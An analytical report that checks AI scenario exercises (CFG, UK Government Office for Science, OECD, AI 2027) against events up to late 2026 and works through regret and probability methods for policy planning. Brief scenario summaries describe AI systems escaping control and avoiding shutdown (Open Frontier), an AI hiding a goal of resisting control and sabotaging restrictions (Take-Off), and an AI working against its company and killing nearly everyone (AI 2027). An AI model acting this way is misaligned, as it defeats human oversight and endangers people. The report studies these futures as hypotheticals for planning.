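The other projection uses RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research tasks designed by METR. An AI scores 0 if it does not improve on the starting solution and 1 if it matches a strong reference solution. CFG starts from 0.75 in 2024 and adds roughly 0.05–0.1 a year in slow scenarios and 0.2–0.25 in fast ones. After four years, the score would be 1.15 at 0.1 a year and 1.75 at 0.25 a year. The latter is just above 1.7, where CFG expects the test to stop being informative. But for Take-off, CFG also adopts a forecast of about 1.21 for the end of 2025, an increase of 0.46 in one year.

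RE-Bench is only a proxy for automated R&D. An AI could beat experts on its seven self-contained tasks without tripling the speed of a company's research, which also depends on choosing good questions and having enough chips to run experiments. CFG says its figures are illustrative and that readers should compare the curves rather than rely on any one number.

### The core parameters in December 2026

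Seventeen months after publication, the nine parameters stand roughly as follows:

- **Met:** useful agents, narrow US lead
- **Not met, as far as outsiders can tell:** automated R&D, scalable alignment, clear front-runner, powerful open-weight models, multilateral agreement
- **Undecidable as worded:** guardrails against misuse, escalating rivalry

Useful agents have very probably arrived. METR estimates that AI agents succeed half the time on tasks that take skilled people about 17 hours, which implies much better odds on a routine job with a few steps. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a report from the UK Government Office for Science, describes AI as having already transformed software development. A strict reader could still object to "reliably" or ask which benchmarks are relevant.

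The American lead is narrow. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Its *Open-weight models* puts the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months, with a model from the Chinese company Z.ai leading the open-weight group. These gaps also mean nobody has a year's lead over all competitors, at least among models outsiders can test.

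Automated R&D is harder to judge because the definition counts an ability that a company has but does not use. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind had seen no significant acceleration in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Other evidence points to faster research. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn found that Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of the human experts on eight research tasks. However, the threshold requires a threefold gain across the whole R&D process, and this result covers only one part of it.

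No known method meets the standard for scalable alignment. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a model that fell short in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters). There is also no binding agreement of the kind CFG describes. Six American companies have made promises to the White House about safety teams and auditors, but these involve only one country and don't limit how capable AI may become.

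The threshold for open-weight models is a good example of a precise definition that misses its purpose. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, uses 104 billion parameters at a time (here, the adjustable numbers inside the model). A common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens,

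where tokens are the pieces of text in the training data. To reach 10²⁷ FLOP, Kimi K3 would have needed about 1,600 trillion tokens. The developer's previous model used 15.5 trillion, according to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025). With that much text, Kimi K3 would have used about 10²⁵ FLOP, 1% of the threshold. Even the largest training run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026, for the closed model Grok 4, used only about half the threshold, though companies keep many such figures secret.

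Kimi K3 is nevertheless powerful. It beat Claude Fable 5, then one of the strongest American models, on 12 of the 35 benchmarks its developer published (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). CFG was worried about dangerous abilities becoming available to anyone, and computing power is a poor measure of that when developers keep learning to build more capable models with less of it. A definition based on how far open-weight models trail closed ones would have been better.

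The two parameters are undecidable for different reasons. No publicly known misuse of AI has killed a million people, but perhaps nobody capable has tried, so this doesn't show that the guardrails could prevent such misuse. To judge rivalry, an observer would need to know the purpose of government projects that may be secret. China's proposed export controls on AI technology show that the competition is serious, but not that both governments are pursuing a decisive advantage. In CFG's own Arms Race story, only 200 trusted people know about the American project in late 2026, so outsiders would be just as uncertain about this parameter.

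If automated R&D and scalable alignment are both still missing, CFG's first exclusion rule eliminates the present world, whatever the answers to the two undecidable questions. That can't have been the intent. Ignoring the alignment parameter when AI is weak would technically fix the problem, but alignment already matters without automated R&D, as OpenAI's decision to hold back a model shows.

### Which scenario fits best

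The parameters alone are not enough to tell which scenario is unfolding. Even in Take-off, AI does not triple the speed of research until 2027, so not having reached that point by December 2026 would be consistent with all five scenarios. The dated chapters are more informative, although CFG did not offer them as predictions.

Plateau matches events least well. It correctly has coding agents becoming routine by mid-2026, but then progress stalls and investment dries up by the end of the year. AI has kept improving quickly, and *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Axios, November 2026) attributes part of that growth to business investment in AI.

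In Big AI, Chinese companies are more than a year behind by early 2027, and the leading American developer of open-weight models has stopped releasing its best ones. The popularity of agents and the dominance of a few American companies fit this story, but the four-month gap does not. In Arms Race, Chinese companies stop publishing model weights in the second half of 2026. However, Moonshot released Kimi K3 that July, and Z.ai had the best open-weight model in Epoch AI's hacking comparison in October.

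The opening of Take-off is closer. In it, a new generation of agents transforms software engineering in 2026, and a Chinese open-weight developer trails only the top American companies. Companies also rush models out after minimal safety checks because they consider a delay too costly. OpenAI's shelved release fits better with Diplomacy, where companies withhold some of their strongest systems while abilities grow faster than the means of controlling them.

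The evidence so far therefore favours Take-off and Diplomacy but doesn't distinguish between them. They should be easier to tell apart by late 2027. In Take-off, AI triples the pace of research inside the leading companies, which outsiders might not see, while Diplomacy involves an accident that becomes known worldwide.

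## Government scenarios for 2030: the United Kingdom and the OECD

The UK Government Office for Science advises ministers and officials and writes for departments that can act on its scenarios, whereas the Centre for Future Generations had to hope that governments would pick up its own. The Office has published two sets of scenarios for AI in 2030. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, published a simpler set in February 2026. None of these three sets includes probabilities.

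### The first UK scenarios

The office wrote its first set quickly in 2023, to inform the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted that November. In the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), staff describe starting with 27 uncertainties and grouping them into five "critical" ones, which matter a great deal and could go either way:

- how capable AI becomes
- who owns it and who can get access to it
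- how safe it is
- how much people and businesses use it
- how far countries cooperate

Each has two extremes, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The staff then compared every extreme with every other, as in general morphological analysis. Five parameters with two values each have 40 such pairs. Removing the implausible combinations left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting:

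- In Unpredictable Advanced AI, open-source developers combine simple tools into powerful agents. Scientists make discoveries with them, criminals attack public services, and terrorists start work on bioweapons.
- In AI Disrupts the Workforce, a few technology giants sell reliable but narrow systems that replace workers, and the public turns against AI.
- In AI "Wild West", moderately capable systems from many countries flood the market, and the police can't keep up with the fraud.
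- In Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, a company launches what it calls AGI. It does a lot of good, but evaluators can't tell whether it is safe or merely knows that they are testing it.
- In AI Disappoints, systems stay inaccurate and investors move on to fusion and quantum computing.

The office left new UK government action out of the scenarios so that departments could add their own policies and see what changed. It also deliberately left out any largely favourable future. This makes sense for finding weaknesses in a plan, but departments can't use the scenarios to test whether a policy would waste the opportunities of a good future.

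In the five stories, safety also varies with access. The two with open access score 1 and 2 out of 5 for safety, and the three in which companies keep tight control score 4 or 5. Because the experts chose no scenario in which a tightly controlled system scores badly on safety, a department using this set could easily conclude from the selection alone that keeping AI in a few companies' hands makes it safe.

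Each story includes turning points for 2025, which readers can now check, although the office did not offer them as predictions. In the "Wild West" story, authoritarian states begin to sell capable AI abroad at competitive prices. China's DeepSeek came close to this in January 2025 with a strong model that had cost far less to train than its Western rivals. In "AI Disappoints", investors flee after a series of delays, and many start-ups collapse. The largest technology companies instead more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025.

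The Government Office for Science published the document months after the date it carries, January 2024. The office calls it the April 2024 report on a contents page, but the foreword to the later report gives the publication date as April 2025. If the 2025 date is right, some of the turning points had already passed when most readers first saw them.

### What members of the public preferred

The office also paid a research company, Thinks, to discuss the scenarios with 32 members of the public in three places. Each person attended two workshops, which gave them time to reconsider their first reactions. They ranked safety above capability and wide use, and held the government and regulators responsible for safety. They expected job losses in almost any future and found the risks easier to picture than the benefits.

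Participants' favourite scenario was AI Disappoints. One liked it because "society is still here, and jobs are still here". The Government Office for Science acknowledges that the scenarios' focus on problems probably influenced these views, and that the exercise was smaller and faster than it should have been. Participants had no good future to choose from and picked the one in which least happened, so their choice doesn't show that they would prefer weak AI to capable AI that was safe and widely shared.

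The workshops are still useful evidence of what people fear and whom they would blame, but poor evidence of what will happen. Participants disagreed about whether AI Disappoints was realistic, and events since then have made it less plausible. The office reports no new public workshops for its 2026 revision.

### The revised set of June 2026

For the revision, the office kept the five critical uncertainties with small changes and added a sixth by separating job losses from the use of AI. Reviewers had pointed out that companies can use AI widely without replacing many people. Experts commented in workshops and peer review, and 13 departments and agencies took part. The office describes the method as unchanged, but it doesn't report a new vote or a new round of eliminating combinations, which would now number 64. Four of the five scenarios are rewrites of old ones.

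Scores in this table run from 1 to 5, and an arrow points from the old score to the new one. A high job displacement score means that AI replaces many workers.

| 2026 scenario | Closest earlier scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | 1 → 1 | 1 → 3 | 4 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 1 | 3 → 3 |
| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | 3 → 1 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 3 | 2 → 2 |
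| Augmented Growth | none | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 3 → 5 | 4 | 1 → 1 |
| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 → 5 | 1 → 2 | 4 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 5 | 2 → 1 |

The scenarios follow three paths for AI capabilities. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows after 2028. AI writes nearly all code and beats experts wherever a computer can check the answer, but people remain better at open-ended work, strategy and negotiation. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI matches an average person on most cognitive tasks and completes projects that would take an experienced worker a month or longer. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually everything from 2029 onward.

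In **Slow Burn**, a stock market correction in 2028 slows the UK economy without causing a recession. Many organisations don't trust AI enough to let it act alone, some political parties campaign against it, and most jobs change but survive.

In **Open Frontier**, conflict in East Asia restricts the supply of chips, so businesses turn to open-weight models, which need less computing power. Chinese systems become the default outside the United States and Europe. Small companies benefit, but so do criminals. Some AI systems escape their operators' control, gather resources and avoid being shut down.

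In **Augmented Growth**, dangerous incidents have pushed allied countries to adopt shared safety standards. People still supervise most of the work AI does, partly because computing power is scarce. Wages rise, but many workers can no longer do their jobs when the AI fails.

In **Transformation Economy**, AI is equally capable, but two American companies control the systems most people use, and employers use AI to replace staff. Only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. Falling wages reduce spending enough to cancel most of the expected growth, and much of the profit leaves the UK.

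In **Take-Off**, a partnership between the US government and leading companies controls the best systems, with China close behind. The leading AI has acquired a goal of resisting human control. It hides this goal and sabotages work that might restrict it. Its operators dismiss the warning signs because they fear losing the race.

Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy are the most useful pair for planning employment policy, because they have the same level of AI but opposite results for workers. The economic outcomes depend heavily on assumptions about demand. Unemployment reaches recession levels in both Transformation Economy and Take-Off, but growth is weak in Transformation Economy and rapid in Take-Off, because in Take-Off investment and spending by the rich make up for lost wages. The Government Office for Science says more economic modelling is under way.

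Augmented Growth also breaks the office's rule against including UK policy. Its safety standards come from allies "including the EU and Five Eyes nations", and the UK belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. A department that wants to test the value of joining such an agreement would first have to remove it from the scenario.

### What made the office revise its scenarios

The annex on updates gives reasons for many of the changed scores but doesn't link any of the changes to an event. For example, the score for use went up in the scenario about mass job losses because many firms would have to adopt AI before so many people lost their jobs. The annex lists the access score for Slow Burn as raised from 1 to 2, but the score in the scenario itself is 3.

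The report's introduction lists the events. AI systems turned from chatbots into agents that plan and carry out long tasks. ChatGPT grew from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025. DeepSeek ended the unchallenged American lead, and US policy moved from safety towards growth.

The office also cites METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete half the time. That length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months. Elsewhere in the report, the office gives a doubling time of about seven months, which comes from earlier research. At that rate, the length would have reached only 39 minutes by February 2026, so a reader who relies on the older figure will underestimate recent progress.

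The scores don't show how far the office raised its expectations of AI. Open Frontier has a capability score of 1, down from 3 in the older "Wild West" scenario, but its AI is far more powerful. It runs cyberattacks lasting weeks and does the work of a competent assistant, whereas the notable advances in the "Wild West" are convincing video and cloned voices. The office scores each uncertainty against the range it considers plausible for 2030, so a 1 now means AI substantially more capable than that of 2026. Its key finding that capabilities "will continue to increase" is therefore an assumption, because the scale excludes scenarios in which they don't.

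The revision also left no scenario that combines rapid progress with wide-open access. The office merged Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5 for both capability and access, into Take-Off, where the public gets the best systems about six months late and notable developers have stopped publishing their models. In the only remaining scenario with wide-open access, progress has slowed. The office reasons that faster progress tends to favour rich companies, but it concedes that the gap between open and closed models has narrowed despite rapid progress. A department deciding how to treat open-weight models needs a scenario where AI advances quickly and anyone can download it, and such a scenario is closer to the present than several of the five scenarios are.

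### The OECD's four trajectories

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, ask only how capable AI will become, and leave governments to work out the consequences. Theirs is a working paper and does not represent the OECD's official view. They used evidence available up to October 2025 and describe four trajectories:

| Trajectory | AI in 2030 | What people still do |
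|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | About as capable as in 2025. Does some tasks that take people hours, with frequent errors | Write detailed prompts, supply context and check results |
| Progress slows | Does well-defined tasks that take people hours or days | Define the task and review important decisions |
| Progress continues | Does many professional tasks on a computer that take people a month | Set the overall direction and limits |
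| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people in cognitive tasks and revises its own plans | Collaborate where needed |

The team described these levels in more detail using nine capability indicators that the OECD had developed with AI researchers and psychologists. The indicators are language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition (judging one's own reasoning), learning and memory, vision, physical manipulation, and robotic intelligence. Each has five levels, and level 5 is human performance. In late 2024, the best AI systems were at level 2 or 3 on all nine.

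The OECD team used nine capability scores where the UK used one, so it could also describe some abilities advancing faster than others. Each OECD trajectory has two variants. The variants include "forgetful AI", "digital-only AI" and "socially-limited AI". These differences matter for policy because they affect which jobs AI could do. Digital-only AI could replace an accountant but not a plumber, whereas AI that is weak at social interaction might do the accounts but not win over the client. However, the OECD scale ends at human level, so it can't measure how far an AI exceeds human ability.

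The trajectories differ in how they answer open technical questions. One is whether larger training runs will keep producing better models. The computing power used for the largest runs has more than quadrupled each year since 2010, and the team cites an estimate that a run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. At a fourfold increase each year, the largest runs would reach that level 6.6 years after GPT-4's release in 2023, so the estimate amounts to the trend continuing until about the end of 2029. Electricity supply may then limit further growth.

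Another question is whether AI that learns to reason through problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics, will also get better at problems without such answers. A third question is whether AI will speed up its own development. In trials at large companies, including Microsoft, programmers with AI assistants completed tasks 26% faster. In another trial, experienced developers were about 20% slower with AI, though they believed it had made them faster.

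The OECD team interviewed experts and had them review the analysis, but did not ask them to vote or give probabilities. The experts had little confidence in their ability to predict progress to 2030 and agreed that none of the trajectories could be dismissed. This gave governments a reason not to plan for only one outcome, but it is a weak claim, because a range from no progress to superhuman AI could hardly turn out wrong.

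The work is closely connected to the International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and written for governments. Hobbs and colleagues thank five members of that report's writing team for discussions and input, and list Bengio among their outside experts. The Safety Report presents much the same range for 2030, from a plateau to dramatic acceleration.

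Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, was also one of the reviewers of the UK's revision, and the UK's middle trajectory shares some phrases with the paper's "progress continues" scenario. Because these three official publications share so many advisers, their similarity adds little to the evidence for any one of them.

### Which trajectory fits late 2026

"Progress stalls" is out of date because it has AI levelling off at roughly its 2025 abilities, and AI has become much more capable since then. Progress could still stop in 2027 or later, but at a much higher level, and a government preparing for that would need a different scenario. "AI Disappoints" is even more out of date, because its systems still struggle with complex reasoning in 2030.

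The "progress slows" scenario also looks too low. In April 2026, METR estimated that AI agents could complete, half the time, tasks that take about 17 hours, which is already two working days. A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.3 more doublings. If task length doubles every seven months, agents would reach a working month in March 2028, and if it doubles every three months, in early 2027. Both dates are well before 2030, when the "progress continues" scenario has AI doing month-long tasks. However, METR's tasks are mostly in software, and most employers need work to succeed more than half the time.

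Mathematics has moved even faster. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), a LessWrong post by djbinder, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. In the UK's Take-Off scenario, AI compresses decades of scientific breakthroughs into years, and in mathematics it has already done so. This also undermines a central assumption of Slow Burn and Open Frontier, that AI will still be poor at producing novel insights in 2030. The slowdown in those scenarios begins only after 2028, so it could still happen, but their description of what AI can't do needs rewriting after only six months.

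Other evidence counts against "progress accelerates". In the UK's version of that trajectory, AI makes errors only exceptionally rarely. According to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly. Accounts also differ on whether AI is speeding up its own development. Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant acceleration, but in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026), the lab's head calls such self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

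The evidence therefore fits the "progress continues" trajectory best, although software and mathematics are advancing faster than it describes. Departments whose work depends on code or formal reasoning should already be planning for the fastest trajectory in those areas, while those that depend on robots or on dealing with people have less reason to do so.

### Testing a policy against every scenario

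The Government Office for Science wants departments to use these scenarios mainly to stress-test policies, rather than as accurate forecasts, by asking how a policy would fare in each future. Officials fill in a grid with a column for each scenario and questions about what would help or hinder the policy, whether it would count as a success in 2030, who would gain or lose, and what to change now. They should prefer a robust policy, which does acceptably in every scenario, to one that does brilliantly in one and fails in the others.

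One way to make this precise is to calculate regret. The regret of a policy in a scenario is the benefit of the best available policy there minus the benefit of the policy chosen:

regret(policy, scenario) = best benefit in that scenario − benefit of this policy.

Suppose a government is considering three ways to help people who lose their jobs to AI. The benefit scores are invented. Higher scores are better, and regrets are in brackets.

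| Policy | Slow Burn | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new programme | 10 (0) | 6 (2) | 0 (10) | 10 |
| Large programme now | 2 (8) | 7 (1) | 10 (0) | 8 |
| Small programme that can expand | 7 (3) | 8 (0) | 7 (3) | 3 |

The small programme has the lowest maximum regret. It is the best policy in only one scenario, but it never scores more than 3 points below the best. If the government considers 5 the minimum acceptable score, it is also the only policy that is acceptable in every scenario.

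A serious weakness of the method is that whoever chooses the scenarios for the table can decide which policy wins. Without Transformation Economy, the largest regrets are 2 for no programme, 8 for the large one and 3 for the small one, so no programme wins. Without Slow Burn, they are 10, 1 and 3 in the same order, so the large programme wins.

The ranking can also change when someone adds a policy that nobody would choose. For example, a universal basic income might score 0 in Slow Burn and Augmented Growth but 18 in Transformation Economy. The best score in Transformation Economy would then be 18, which would raise the small programme's largest regret to 11 and leave the large programme's at 8. The basic income's largest regret would be 10, so the government would switch from the small programme to the large one, even though neither programme's scores had changed.

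The office's first report lists three "low regret" steps: reducing bias in AI, teaching people to use it and cooperating with other countries. These would probably help in most futures, and they are so general that hardly any scenario could count against them. But nobody calculated a regret for them, and the office didn't compare their costs with those of other uses of the money.

### Scenarios and probabilities together

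Convergence Analysis makes the general case for this approach in its AI Clarity programme, which sets out possible AI scenarios and looks for strategies that work across them. Its researchers think scenario planning complements forecasting. Forecasts are useful where people have a record of getting similar questions right, but no such record exists for the arrival of transformative AI. Experts and skilled forecasters also disagree widely, as they did about extinction in the 2022 tournament. Governments can start comparing strategies across scenarios now, without waiting for agreement that may not come before they need a plan.

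The obvious objection is that a table without probabilities gives an unlikely future as much influence as a likely one. Suppose Slow Burn has a probability of 80%, Augmented Growth 15% and Transformation Economy 5%. The expected benefit of having no new programme is

0.8 × 10 + 0.15 × 6 + 0.05 × 0 = 8.9,

compared with 7.15 for the small programme and 3.15 for the large one. Choosing by largest regret would mean paying for a programme mainly because of a future with a 1 in 20 chance.

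Governments can still have good reason to plan for unlikely disasters. If having no programme led to a collapse worth −100 instead of 0 in Transformation Economy, the expected benefit of having no programme would drop to 3.9, and the small programme would be better even if that scenario had only a 5% probability. Using probabilities lets a government account for both how bad a future would be and how likely it is, whereas regret reflects only how bad it would be.

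The two methods work best together, because a decision rarely needs an exact probability. In the original example, if Augmented Growth stays at 15% and q is the probability of Transformation Economy, having no programme has an expected benefit of 9.4 − 10q. The small programme's expected benefit stays at 7.15, so it is better than no programme if q is above 22.5%. Experts who estimate q at 30% and 60% don't need to agree, because both would reject having no programme. If they estimate it at 10% and 30%, the government can ask them to look further into whether q is above 22.5%.

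The UK scenarios are not yet suited to this kind of calculation. The Government Office for Science says they can overlap and the world could move from one to another, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100%. It also argues that more data cannot resolve deep uncertainty, though data can at least narrow it, as the fate of the AI Disappoints scenario shows. Departments could start by estimating the probabilities of the three capability trajectories, which are much more clearly mutually exclusive than the five scenarios.

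### Evidence that departments have used the scenarios

The office says that departments across government have used the first set to test policies and that the set remains in regular demand. It describes only one case in detail, a study by the Department of Health and Social Care. Officials there adapted the scenarios Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off to health and care and extended them further into the future. They interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry about whether the results were credible and complete, then revised the scenarios in response.

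The department assumed that AI would be highly capable and asked how the health system would use it, govern it and benefit from it. Events in 2026 support that assumption. But its three scenarios also have the highest scores for use, 4 or 5 out of 5, and the office warns that very capable AI could still be little used. In Slow Burn, public opposition keeps AI out of some parts of healthcare. Unless the department lowered use in its own versions, it didn't test its plans against a future where the technology works but patients or staff refuse it. Leaving out that future favours large investments, as in the regret table.

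The case study shows that officials took the scenarios seriously enough to spend time on them. It doesn't name a policy that the department adopted, dropped or changed as a result, and neither UK report names one for any other department. Such decisions may exist, since governments don't publish most of their internal planning. A department could demonstrate an effect by recording its preferred policy before a stress test, then publishing the policy it chose afterwards and which scenario led to any change.

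## AI 2027: a single detailed scenario checked against events

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. It is a story about an imaginary company, OpenBrain, with dated events and figures for computing power, revenue and test scores. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) call it their best guess about the arrival of superhuman AI and give their goal as predictive accuracy. Unlike the governments behind the scenarios for 2030, they wanted people to score their work.

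In the story, AI agents are unreliable in mid-2025 but speed up programming by early 2026. China gathers its AI companies into one national effort and later steals one of OpenBrain's best models. During 2027, OpenBrain's AI takes over programming and then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. Along the way, the company finds evidence that its AI is working against it. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues anyway, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, it switches to systems that people can monitor, and a small group of executives and officials gains enormous power.

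### How the team wrote it

The team wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then asked what would happen next, and repeated this until it reached an ending. It then discarded the draft and went through the same process again. The team wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In separate research supplements, the team explains its reasoning on questions such as when AI will automate coding, how fast takeoff will be and what goals AI will have.

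Writing a scenario one period at a time can make its events happen too fast. Suppose each step towards superintelligence has a 50% chance of taking one month, a 30% chance of taking two and a 20% chance of taking six. A writer who always picks the most likely duration will get through ten steps in 10 months, but ten steps take 23 months on average. The AI 2027 team also used trends and models, so the effect on the scenario's dates may have been small.

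Kokotajlo had already published a scenario of this kind, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It describes each year up to 2026. According to the AI 2027 team, it got many things wrong but correctly predicted models that reason step by step in text, heavy use of computing power to answer questions, training runs costing $100 million, and sweeping controls on chip exports. Kokotajlo has since acknowledged that AI propaganda was less effective than he had feared. The successes are impressive, but his own team chose which ones to list and didn't count the misses.

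### The most likely year was not the median

In November 2025, the team added a note to prevent a common misunderstanding of the title. At publication, 2027 was the team's mode, or single most likely year, for the arrival of AGI. The members' medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later because AGI could be delayed by decades but couldn't arrive in the past.

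*Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post by co-author Scott Alexander, says that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. The team kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggests treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that about one future in five would move at least as quickly. The team therefore expected events to run somewhat behind AI 2027.

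### Grading the predictions for 2025

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated how fast each quantity was moving compared with the scenario. A multiplier of 1 means that it was on schedule, and 0.5 means that it was moving half as fast. For a quantity that rises steadily, the calculation amounts to

pace = time the scenario took to reach a level ÷ time the world took to reach it.

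For example, the leading AI company in the scenario is worth $500 billion in June 2025, two to three months after publication. OpenAI was worth that much in October, after six months. By this measure, progress was 33% to 50% as fast as in the scenario, and Lifland later put the figure at 44%. A multiplier gives partial credit for a near miss, and readers can also use it to adjust the dates of later events.

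| Quantity | In AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Leading company's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Largest training run | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Agent-1 | Probably none much larger than GPT-4.5's, from February 2025 |

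Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the results of the 15 quantitative predictions within each category, then across categories. This gave an overall pace of 58–66%, depending on the method, which they summarised as roughly 65%. Combining the 15 predictions directly gives higher figures, a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule.

Suppose, for example, that all seven compute predictions run at 100%, and the other eight, two in each of four categories, run at 50%. The average over all predictions is 73%, but the average over the five categories is 60%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average over categories, which gives the lower figure here, because they are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it.

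One result depends on which version of the forecast is used. METR also measures the length of coding tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. This length was growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the team's 2025 model in which superhuman programmers arrive in March 2027, but at only 66% of the pace in the graph the team had shared. The two figures differ because the graph contained an error.

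AI's speedup of AI research scored only 17%, although the later part of the scenario depends on it. Lifland and Kokotajlo say they set the starting point too high. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the scenario, so the comparison showed little progress. In a reply to readers, the AI Futures Project notes that it wrote AI 2027 before METR published the trial in which AI slowed experienced programmers down. Kokotajlo thinks the rate of improvement was close to what he had expected. If so, the low score reflects a mistake about the state of AI in early 2025 more than one about how fast it improved.

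Lifland and Kokotajlo assessed the claims without numbers by commenting on each passage of the text. They found most of these claims on schedule. For instance, coding agents were changing programmers' work, while general personal assistants struggled to attract users. They also admitted that some predictions were easy, such as the description of how companies train models to follow written rules, which was already accurate in April 2025.

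They also recorded misses. In the scenario, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real gap between the top American companies was zero to two months. The scenario also has no unprompted incidents in 2025 as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, which the "MechaHitler" episode involving the chatbot Grok may contradict. These verdicts are informative, but they follow no scoring rule and come from two of the people who wrote the scenario.

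### A faster pace in mid-2026

In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that newer data put the pace at about 75%. The following month, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70–90%. Part of this increase may come from a change in which predictions were counted. The update dropped the old benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss, and the compute predictions for late 2025. It also left out the Chinese company's computing budget because there was too little data. Without a new score for the old set, readers can't tell how much of the increase reflects faster progress.

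The largest error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion. The survey the team had chosen showed no increase, although the team thought AI had clearly become more prominent. One reader trusted the survey over the team's impression, because people who work on AI mostly hear from others who care about it. The team accepted that a survey chosen in advance deserves more trust than its own impressions when there is no other evidence. It also considered leaving public opinion out, since AI doesn't improve faster when more people know about it. Leaving it out makes sense for estimating when AI will reach a milestone, but a grade for the whole scenario should include public opinion.

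The pace can be used to move the later dates. In the scenario, takeoff starts with the full automation of coding around the beginning of 2027, 21 months after publication, and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year, after 33 months. At a 65% pace, these become 21 / 0.65 = 32 months and 33 / 0.65 = 51 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo accordingly give late 2027 to mid-2029. The same calculation for other speeds gives:

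| Pace | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 70% | October 2027 | March 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |

Raising the pace from 65% to 75% brings superintelligence forward by about seven months. The calculation assumes that one multiplier applies to the whole scenario. However, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and adjusting for this moved their range for a 65% pace to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The takeoff could also be faster than the table suggests, because it depends on AI improving AI, and slow progress beforehand doesn't imply that this feedback will be weak.

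### Checks by other people

An early outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that the scenario's predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September. It also noted that these predictions were the easiest to verify.

An independent online tracker divides the scenario into 53 predictions and assigns each to one of six levels. AI agents collect the evidence every week, and the person who runs the site approves any change. In spring 2026, the results were:

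| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The tracker's maker reports that 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51%, are confirmed, ahead or on track. Excluding the nine that nobody can test yet raises this to 27 of 44, or 61%, and also excluding the emerging ones raises it to 27 of 31, or 87%. A stricter count of only the 14 confirmed predictions gives 26%. The result therefore depends heavily on which predictions are counted. All of these percentages also give a routine prediction about coding agents as much weight as one about an international crisis.

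The tracker's maker also thinks the risks in AI 2027 are arriving before the abilities that were supposed to cause them. The main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown security flaws. The tracker compares it with Agent-2, which the scenario describes in early 2027, so it counts the model as about a year early. But FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compares the same model with a passage set in late 2025, in which Agent-1 becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code. By that comparison, Mythos was a few months late.

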